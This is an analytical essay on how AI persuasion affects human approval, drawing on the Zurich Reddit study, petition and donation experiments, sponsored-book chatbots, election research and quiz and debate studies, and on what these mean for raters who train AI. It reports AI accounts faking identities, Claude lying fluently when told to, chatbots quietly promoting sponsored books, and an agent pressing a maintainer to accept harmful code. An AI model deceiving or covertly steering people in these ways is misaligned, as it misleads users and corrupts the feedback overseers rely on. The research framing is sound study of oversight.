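Approving something is an act, even when it only takes a click, and people don't always act on the opinions they report. Experiments suggest that AI can change what people do as well as what they think. It has won awards on a debating forum, raised money for charity, collected petition signatures and steered readers towards particular books. But in the largest of these experiments, the approach that changed opinions most wasn't the one that got the most people to act, so how much AI changes people's attitudes is a poor guide to how much it changes what they approve.

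### Deltas on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply persuades the poster to reconsider, they award its author a "delta". One poster, for example, thought teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than their colleagues. Someone asked why schools shouldn't pay all teachers more, and the poster replied "Good argument" and gave a delta.

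A delta is a form of approval, because the poster has read an argument and publicly judged it favourably. But it measures whether the argument persuaded the poster, which a bad argument can also do.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post replies on the forum without telling its users. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. The first saw only the post. The second also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had guessed from the poster's history. The third was GPT-4o, further trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies, a language model picked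 the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner.

The first version earned deltas on 16.8% of posts, the second on 18.0% and the third on 9.0%. The researchers put the rate for direct replies by humans at 2.7%. Personal data made no clear difference, as in most of the controlled experiments on attitudes. The third version, which was trained on past winners, did worst. This fits the 2025 finding that imitating persuasive conversations didn't make Llama significantly more persuasive. However, the other two versions drew on several models, so the training may not be the only reason.

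### Why the human comparison is shaky

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three versions of the AI, so the comparison between those versions is sound. Human commenters, however, chose which posts to answer.

Some of the AI's lead could come from how the rates are calculated. The AI accounts wrote about one comment per post, so each post counts about equally in their average, while busy posts dominate the human average. Suppose two posters each award one delta, but one receives 5 replies and the other 95. The human rate is 2 out of 100, or 2%. A commenter of exactly average skill who wrote one of the replies to each post would have a 20% chance of a delta on the first and about a 1% chance on the second, for an average of 10.5%. The researchers reported that their results held up across topics and levels of readability, and after they allowed for how quickly the AI replied, but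 none of those checks removes this problem.

Other figures for human success are much higher. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) puts the usual share of counterarguments that win a delta at 10% to 15%. By that measure, the two better versions of the AI would be only slightly ahead of humans.

Another problem is that the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts the AI accounts had commented on. If the three groups were about equal in size, those 478 posts produced around 70 deltas. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut the AI's overall rate from about 15% to under 7%, which is still more than twice the researchers' figure for humans. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, although that comment total may include several from the same discussion.

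The posters are also unusual because they come to the forum willing to reconsider a view and invite strangers to argue against it. This shouldn't favour AI over humans when both answer the same posts, but it makes the rates a poor guide to how often other people would change their minds. A paid rater, for example, may be harder to persuade because she hasn't asked to have her mind changed, or easier because she has no opinion to defend.

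### Approval for invented lives

Nobody graded the arguments for quality, so there is no way to calculate a false approval rate. But many comments contained claims that were certainly false. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI's comments after the forum's moderators released them. In 43% of these, the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or having survived a trauma. Jaidka and Ahmed checked the labels on 100 comments and found no systematic errors. They didn't study which comments won deltas, so it isn't known whether the false identities helped win them.

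They also argue that the AI's comments differed sharply from human ones, with more appeals to authority and more disagreement. The first difference is plausible, although their human figures come from other discussions on the forum. The second is less convincing because they found disagreement in 93% of the AI's comments on a forum that requires every direct reply to challenge the poster's view.

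One of the main ethical objections was to the false identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling users would have made the study impossible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers have to inform participants about even low risks.

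The researchers also deceived the AI. Their instructions to the model that profiled users, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The best-known field result on AI persuasion comes from a withdrawn draft. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish.

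OpenAI has tested its models on discussions from the same forum without deceiving anyone. Retraction Watch reports that the company used a downloaded copy of the discussions in persuasion tests that came to light in early 2025. It's unclear whether OpenAI still runs these tests.

### Giving away a bonus

Unlike awarding a delta, donating costs money. In the last of their four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to use concrete facts to explain what individual donations achieve.

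Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pp of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pp. Claude persuaded more people to give something than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more each.

Participants then rated their partner on 14 statements about the conversation, on topics such as emotion, planning and the usefulness of a gift. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such uniform results may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Developers who ask raters to score accuracy, clarity and helpfulness separately could have the same problem, because a rater who has been persuaded may score an answer higher on all three.

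We can't tell from the experiment whether Claude's donors made a better decision, since there is no correct amount to give. The money was also a small windfall, and people may be more careful with their wages.

### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions. The experiments involved 14,779 adults in the UK and used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

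People who talked to a persuasive AI, for seven minutes on average, were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Support for the petitions also rose. AI can therefore affect both opinions and actions, but an approach that has a larger effect on one may not have a larger effect on the other.

Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but both are very imprecise because there were so few conditions. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be as high as 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second.

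The effects of particular instructions are stronger evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other persuasive instructions. But it increased petition signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the same instruction was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, which it increased by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points. An AI that could mix all the strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points.

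Across conditions, participants' sense of having learned something also correlated closely with the effect on opinions (0.87 and 0.85) but was unrelated to the effect on petition signing. The claim-density account of persuasion may therefore apply to opinions but not to actions.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's minds and getting them to act are different tasks. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. Many of the extra signatures probably came from people who already agreed with the petition and only needed prompting to sign.

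Some approvals, such as a thumbs-up, may work like this, because they are optional and many satisfied users never give them. A chatbot that ended each answer by asking for a thumbs-up could collect more of them than one that didn't ask, without changing anyone's opinion of its answers. A rater who has to choose between two answers doesn't need to be prompted, so her choice is probably closer to a stated opinion than to a petition signature.

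### Choosing a book

People could reasonably disagree about the merits of the petitions and the charity. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, avoided this difficulty by choosing at random which books the AI would promote. They asked 2,012 Americans who read ebooks to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive their chosen book after the study. Some used a search engine and others a chatbot running one of five recent models. Software randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored.

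| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

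(The last column is the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Readers using the search engine or the neutral chatbot picked one at fairly close to that rate, so the conversational format had little effect by itself. Compared with the search engine, the chatbot told to persuade redirected about half of the readers who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. Sponsored books were no better suited to readers on average, so a choice made with this chatbot's help revealed much less about which book the reader would have liked best.

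Only 22% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually identified it correctly, as 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Their main difficulty was noticing that the chatbot was steering them. The share who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some people may also have decided that openly disclosed promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the 22% figure is too low.

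The openly persuasive chatbots rarely made outright false claims, but they often embellished their descriptions of sponsored books. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this. That correlation doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choice, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each reader. But it suggests that, as with paltering, checking claims one by one would have missed much of the steering.

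A rater who compares answers from two separate systems has some protection here, because neither system controls how the other presents its answer. Someone who asks a single AI agent to lay out the options and then approves one lacks that protection, because the same agent presents them all.

### Did the readers mind?

Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups, and the researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. This is a weak test. Most people in every group preferred the dollar, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, which means few of them valued their choice much. The books also came from lists of the decade's best, so a steered reader may still have ended up with a good one.

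When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search engine group, which could be chance. Before learning about the sponsorship, readers who had used a chatbot, including a persuasive one, were more satisfied with the experience than those who had used the search engine, so a company that relied on satisfaction scores would not have noticed that its chatbot was steering people.

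The readers weren't spending their own money, and nobody had asked them to check the chatbot's work. People who review software have more at stake, because they have to deal with the consequences of what they accept. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent pressed a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, and he refused.

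## Political field experiments: do small campaign effects imply a ceiling?

Political campaigns rarely change anyone's vote in a general election, even when they send trained canvassers to people's doors. Some researchers take this as a sign that AI won't persuade people on a large scale either. Their conclusion may not extend to raters, because most of what protects voters from campaigns is missing when a rater judges an answer.

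### What campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies. Most of these studies randomly chose which voters a real campaign would contact, then compared their support for the candidate with that of the other voters. In the last two months before a general election, personal contact such as a phone call or a visit raised support by an average of 0.58 percentage points (range of uncertainty −0.50 to 1.66). Mail, television and online ads raised it by 0.28 points, and either effect could be zero. From the earlier experiments alone, Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that a campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800.

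In their own experiments, canvassers from Working America asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. Voters in the control group also answered the door but heard a placebo message. Working America had raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, so poor canvassing probably doesn't explain its failure to change votes in 2016.

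Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, a sample of Americans watched either one or two current campaign ads or an ad for car insurance. The average campaign ad moved viewers' opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved their intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The effects were small for every kind of ad and viewer the researchers compared. However, they measured the effect of one more ad in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later ran digital ads that were shown more than 1.1 million times and also found only a small effect on actual vote share.

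### Why AI might face a ceiling

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 preprint, extends this scepticism to AI. It predicts that most people will still consume little political news, and that changing public opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult.

There is also some direct evidence of a ceiling. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages by 24 language models on ten American political issues. According to the preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), 25,982 people took part. A message by a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about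 as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were probably more than twenty times larger. No model was significantly more persuasive than the messages human researchers wrote for comparison.

Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for coherence and relevance, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores on both. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 percentage points for messages of this kind, but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

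AI's average effect in the 2026 conversation experiments was above 12 percentage points, so a ceiling for short messages doesn't apply to persuasion in general. But the short-message ceiling may be more relevant to raters who only read finished answers. It's also unclear how much conversation adds. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which long dialogues and customized messages worked no better than a single basic argument, whereas conversation did better in the 2025 British experiments.

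### The cost of getting people to listen

Another argument for small effects is that even persuasive AI can only influence people who encounter it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a 2025 essay, argues that researchers have focused too much on how far a message moves each person who sees it and too little on how many people see it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, tried to estimate what it costs to expose people to a persuasive chatbot. In their first experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher worked equally well. The researchers then bought ads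 on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. In one campaign, which offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the ad and only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message.

The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. The comparison depends heavily on their acknowledged assumptions that the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect in the real world and that ads would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median expert said 14%. At that figure, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

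### Chatbots during real campaigns

The main evidence that AI can overcome voters' resistance is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). Around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Brewminate puts the shift among Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot at just over 2 points, although Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reverses the two figures. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about 10 points.

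These effects are larger than those usually found for video ads, but they contradict Kalla and Broockman less directly than they seem to. The participants had agreed to take part, knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and answered right afterwards. They mostly changed how warmly they felt about a candidate. According to Science News, few changed how they planned to vote.

More recent models have also been more persuasive than campaign ads. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. On the same tuition question, chatbots raised support by 20.3 pp and a short campaign video by 13.5 pp. The earlier study found no such lead, but better models may not fully explain the change, because the chatbots in the first new experiment also wrote more (about 614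 words per conversation, compared with roughly 260 to 280 in the earlier experiments) and worked from different instructions.

The new results also complicate the claim-density account. Telling models to persuade with information made no clear difference overall but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Attention

Many people ignore politics and may never receive a campaign's message. This limits what campaigns can achieve, but it doesn't explain the small effects in these experiments. Working America's canvassers spoke to voters face to face. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, 91% to 96% of people who had watched a campaign ad remembered seeing one, according to the paper's *Errata*, which don't change its conclusions.

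Inattention gives raters little protection, because developers pay them to read. Chen and colleagues could get a voter to talk to a chatbot for about $2.39 on Prolific, a paid-research website. That is expensive for a campaign that needs millions of voters, but it is within the range Lambert gives for the price of a single human preference. Rating is also much more like taking part in the experiment than like watching YouTube, where nobody asks viewers to pay attention. The experts who expected ads to lose most of their effect outside the experiment had such viewers in mind.

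Raters sometimes skim, but this probably makes things worse. Someone who reads quickly can still see that an answer is long and full of figures, but is less likely to notice that one of them is wrong.

### Firm views

Kalla and Broockman think party loyalty is a large part of the explanation. Most American voters already agree with their party on the issues, so telling them more about a candidate gives them little reason to switch. In primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label, campaigns did persuade people. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts measure to legalize psychedelics.

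Coppock and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Independents were no easier to persuade than Democrats or Republicans, and ads worked no better in the primaries than in the general election. Perhaps party loyalty matters less than how much people have already heard about the candidates, since by 2016 even independents had heard a lot about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

Either way, the ibuprofen rater has no such defence, because she has no loyalty to an answer about drug interactions and may never have thought about the question. Her choice is also easier to change than a partisan's vote, even if a message shifts both opinions by the same amount. If a message moves everyone a tenth of a standard deviation towards one option, about 4% of people switch sides when they start out evenly split, but only about 0.5% do when 98% already prefer the other option.

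Some raters have firm views. A programmer who has used a language for ten years will resist a false claim about it, and a rater with strong politics may resist almost any argument about immigration. Only the programmer's resistance is useful to an AI developer. A rater who rejects every argument against her party approves good and bad arguments for it alike, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. Small average effects in elections could come from this kind of stubbornness or from an ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

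In one exception in Kalla and Broockman's data, campaigns seemed able to change votes when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaigns identified voters who would care about it. This result is more encouraging because those voters may have been responding to relevant information they had lacked, as a developer would want a rater to do. But Kalla and Broockman warn that these results could be flukes.

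### Replies from the other side

Kalla and Broockman think campaign effects are small partly because voters have heard most of what both sides have to say by the end of a campaign, so one more conversation adds little. They reject the common explanation that the two sides cancel each other out. An opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the experiment can't reply only to those the campaign contacted, so the reply also reaches the control group and leaves the difference between the two groups intact.

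A user who gives a single answer a thumbs-up usually sees no opposing case. A rater who compares two answers may see one, but only if the answers disagree. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 80% of the time and the developer samples two answers independently. Both answers will be wrong in 64% of pairs, so the rater can only choose the more appealing error. Only 32% of pairs will contain one right answer and one wrong one. Comparison therefore protects raters least on the questions a model most often gets wrong. A developer could reduce this problem by pairing answers from different models, provided that the models don't make the same mistakes.

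### Time to fade

Voters decide on a fixed date, and much of an early campaign's effect has faded by then. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured this decay.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon afterwards | Early contact, measured near or after the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 pp | −0.7 pp | +1.6 pp |
| Television, Texas governor | +5.4 pp | −0.2 pp | +1.2 pp |
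| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | +5.9 pp | −0.2 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Canvassing, Washington legislature | +5.8 pp | +1.9 pp | not tested |

(Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant.)

Like the voters in the first column, raters answer within minutes, and no campaign has prepared them for the argument. The last column suggests that fading isn't the only cause of small effects, since contact near the election did little even when researchers measured its effect immediately. AI's effects on voters also fade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on Lin and colleagues' work, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month, but later fading doesn't help a developer who has already recorded a rater's approval.

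### Limits that could still apply to raters

A ceiling on the persuasiveness of single messages would help developers if every leading model had reached it, because comparisons between the models would then depend more on quality.

But individual messages can differ a lot even when models don't. After allowing for issue and model size, the standard deviation of message effects in the single-message study was 3.4 pp, compared with 1.0 pp between models. If message effects follow a bell curve, always picking the best of 12 messages would add about 5.6 pp, nearly twice the gain from a model ten times larger. Nobody can pick that accurately, and some of the variation probably comes from garbled messages by small models. Still, campaigns already benefit from much smaller differences. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Tappin, Slezak and colleagues examined 146 experiments in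 which American campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. They found small but meaningful variation in how well the ads persuaded.

Small effects can also grow in training. Suppose a system starts out equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer, and persuasion leads people to prefer the wrong one 54% of the time. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, a system trained to the theoretical optimum would give the wrong answer about 83% of the time. If persuasion instead raised preference for the wrong answer from 50% to 50.58%, matching the 0.58 pp effect that Kalla and Broockman found for personal contact, the system would give it only about 56% of the time. The smaller effect is also harder for a reward model to learn, because distinguishing it from chance takes roughly 30,000 comparisons, compared with about 600 for the larger one.

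## Experiments with checkable answers

When a question has a known answer, such as which ship Charles Darwin sailed on, we can count how often people accept right and wrong answers and calculate how much their acceptance reveals. We can't do this when a voter changes sides, because nobody can say whether the change was right. In one such quiz experiment, an AI made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, by about the same amount. Other experiments suggest that a second adviser arguing the opposite side can undo much of the damage, if the advisers know things the person judging doesn't.

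### A quiz with paid persuaders

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and 354 tried to influence them. Software randomly assigned quiz takers to work alone, chat with a human persuader, or chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also told the persuader which answer to argue for on each question, which could be right or wrong. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its advice "may or may not be helpful".

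The basic fee was £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses, so both sides had a reason to try.

Some questions tested general knowledge. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incan or the fictitious "Shiamesh" civilization lacked writing. The rest called for forecasts, such as whether the American stock market would be higher in two weeks. Persuaders saw the right answer to every question except the forecasts, for which they saw the recent trend.

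The researchers told Claude that it was playing a game with a partner who had agreed to be lied to, and Claude lied fluently. When one quiz taker wasn't sure whether Darwin had sailed on the Beagle, Claude said the ship was HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% of the time when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but its lead was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer.

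### What an accepted answer revealed

If following the persuader counts as approval, these rates show how much approval reveals about whether an answer is right. Liu and colleagues don't calculate likelihood ratios, but their figures imply that quiz takers were 1.94 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one from Claude, and 2.41 times as likely from a human. Persuaders argued for the right answer about half the time, so an answer accepted from Claude was right 66% of the time, compared with 71% for one accepted from a human. Knowing whether a quiz taker accepted an answer provides about 0.16 bits of information about its correctness for Claude and 0.20 bits for the human persuaders.

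The forecasts complicate the comparison because Liu and colleagues counted someone as following honest advice if their answer matched the recent trend, whether or not the trend continued. Without the forecasts, the likelihood ratio rises to 2.35 for Claude and 3.18 for humans, so acceptance of Claude's advice is still less informative than acceptance of human advice.

Persuasion may not have destroyed information, because the quiz takers might have done even worse on their own. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Suppose we offered such a person one of the two answers at random, and she accepted it whenever it matched her own choice. She would accept 70.2% of right answers and 29.8% of wrong ones. The table shows the same calculation for everyone, using the actual outcomes of the forecasts.

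| Quiz takers | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Accepted answers that were right | Rejected answers that were wrong | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.36 | 70% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.07 | 67% | 74% | 0.12 bits |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.84 | 65% | 76% | 0.11 bits |
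| Alone (second experiment) | 75.3% | 24.7% | 3.05 | 75% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| With DeepSeek v3 (second experiment) | 83.6% | 42.2% | 1.98 | 66% | 78% | 0.14 bits |

In the first experiment, an acceptance was weaker evidence that an answer was right when Claude was involved, but a rejection was stronger evidence that it was wrong, and the total information hardly changed. This is because Claude made quiz takers readier to say yes, by 0.4 standard deviations for both right and wrong answers, but did not affect how well they could tell the two apart. That ability, measured by d′ in signal detection theory, was 1.06 when they worked alone, 1.09 with a human persuader and 1.06 with Claude. They still relied on what they already knew, and Claude did not change that knowledge.

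These figures are approximate because they come from averages over people and questions that differed a lot. But the pattern holds without the forecasts, with d′ at roughly 1.7 for people working alone and 1.8 for people with either kind of persuader.

A pure change in readiness does little harm when raters compare two equally persuasive answers.

The second experiment was less reassuring. Liu and colleagues recruited another 559 Americans, replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, and used DeepSeek v3 as the only persuader. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued honestly but fell by 17.5 points when it lied. Discrimination fell from 1.37 to 1.18, and the information in people's verdicts fell by more than a quarter. The paper doesn't test whether these combined losses could be due to chance, but a rough calculation suggests they are probably real.

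The new questions may have contributed more to this result than DeepSeek's skill at persuasion. Someone who vaguely remembers that the CIA tested LSD on unwitting people may be easier to talk out of that belief than someone who knows that Popeye eats spinach. DeepSeek wasn't an exceptional persuader. On the types of question that both experiments used, it did about as well as the humans had at arguing for right answers and somewhat better at arguing for wrong ones (34.7% against 28.2%).

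These results are for an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. People would have done better with Claude than alone if it had argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. If it had done so 80% of the time and people had trusted it exactly as much, they would have averaged 77% correct, whereas agreeing with everything would have given them 80%. When an AI system is usually right and the rater knows little, her judgement adds errors, and a developer can learn less from her approval than from the system's track record.

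### Growing distrust

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its success fell by about one point per question while theirs did not fall. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude was lying, where its success fell by 1.6 points per question. The decline for right answers was small enough to be chance. If both trends were straight lines, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance rose from about 1.7 on the first question to about 2.2 on the tenth. DeepSeek's success followed a similar pattern.

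Quiz takers didn't learn the right answers until the end, so they must have relied on what they already knew to catch the AI's errors. Liu and colleagues found that after someone had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of this gap may exist because stubborn people are more likely to have such an experience. But people with human partners showed no comparable gap, and that group should have included just as many stubborn people.

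It is unclear why people forgave humans. About nine in ten of Claude's partners realized they were talking to an AI, but half of the people talking to a human wrongly believed the same, and they were no less compliant than the other half. The AI systems also repeated their rhetorical habits more than humans did, according to counts by another Claude model, and this repetition may have made their arguments look like tactics.

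This is encouraging if raters know enough to catch some errors. A rater who notices mistakes about subjects she knows might become warier of the system in general. But she would need to know which system she is reading, and developers who compare models usually hide this to keep judgements fair.

### Length, certainty and confidence

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders. It also used more of what Liu and colleagues call maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and fewer hedges, such as "maybe".

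Liu and colleagues tried to work out which of these differences explained Claude's lead of about 8 points. In a statistical model with five language features, only maximizers had a statistically significant role, accounting for 1.4 points, so the researchers suggest that Claude's air of certainty helped it persuade. But their best estimate for the number of words is larger, at 4.8 points, and is not significant only because its range of uncertainty is so wide (−1.4 to 10.9). DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. The list of maximizers also omits "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the sample conversations. Length could well be the bigger factor, as the claim-density account would predict, but the experiment didn't vary length or certainty separately.

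The effect on people's confidence is clearer.

| Quiz takers | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 66.5% | 70.2% |
| With a human persuader | 75.3% | 70.2% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9% | 68.8% |
| Alone (second experiment) | 68.8% | 75.3% |
| With DeepSeek v3 (second experiment) | 78.7% | 70.7% |

(For people with a persuader, accuracy is the midpoint between questions with honest and dishonest advice.)

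People working alone were slightly underconfident. Talking to a persuader made them overconfident without making them more accurate. Long explanations can't be the main cause, because human persuaders wrote 14 words to Claude's 70 and still had more than two thirds of Claude's effect. Hearing a partner argue for an answer seems to be enough to make people overconfident, even when the partner may be lying.

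Quiz takers were still more often right when they felt surer, and this was as true with Claude as with a human. A developer could therefore give more weight to a rater's confident judgements, but shouldn't treat "80% sure" as an 80% chance of being right.

### One adviser or two

The quiz takers heard only one side of each question. Several research groups have tested what happens when a judge hears both. In the one-sided version, which they call consultancy, an expert argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions the expert before choosing. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

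*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories. Because the stories were invented, judges could not rely on what they already knew. The experts could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. The 19 participants, who took turns as experts and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

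Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between humans and in 74% of consultations with a single human. The consultants quoted more of the story in each round than the debaters, and the consultations were longer. But a dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that mattered, and the judge had no way of knowing it existed. This happened in 52% of the consultations in which the judge was wrong. In a debate, the opponent would usually quote the missing passage.

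An opponent also makes unsupported claims more credible. If one debater says that the captain dies in the last chapter and the other doesn't deny it, the judge can probably believe it. The same claim from a lone consultant is very weak evidence unless he quotes the passage. Michael and colleagues think this is why debaters needed fewer quotations.

Judges who had a single human consultant also handled their own uncertainty badly. The researchers scored them on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. The average judge would have scored higher by calling the two answers equally likely at the start and stopping there.

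In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. Tired or hurried raters would presumably make the last two mistakes more often.

### Whether better persuaders help or hurt

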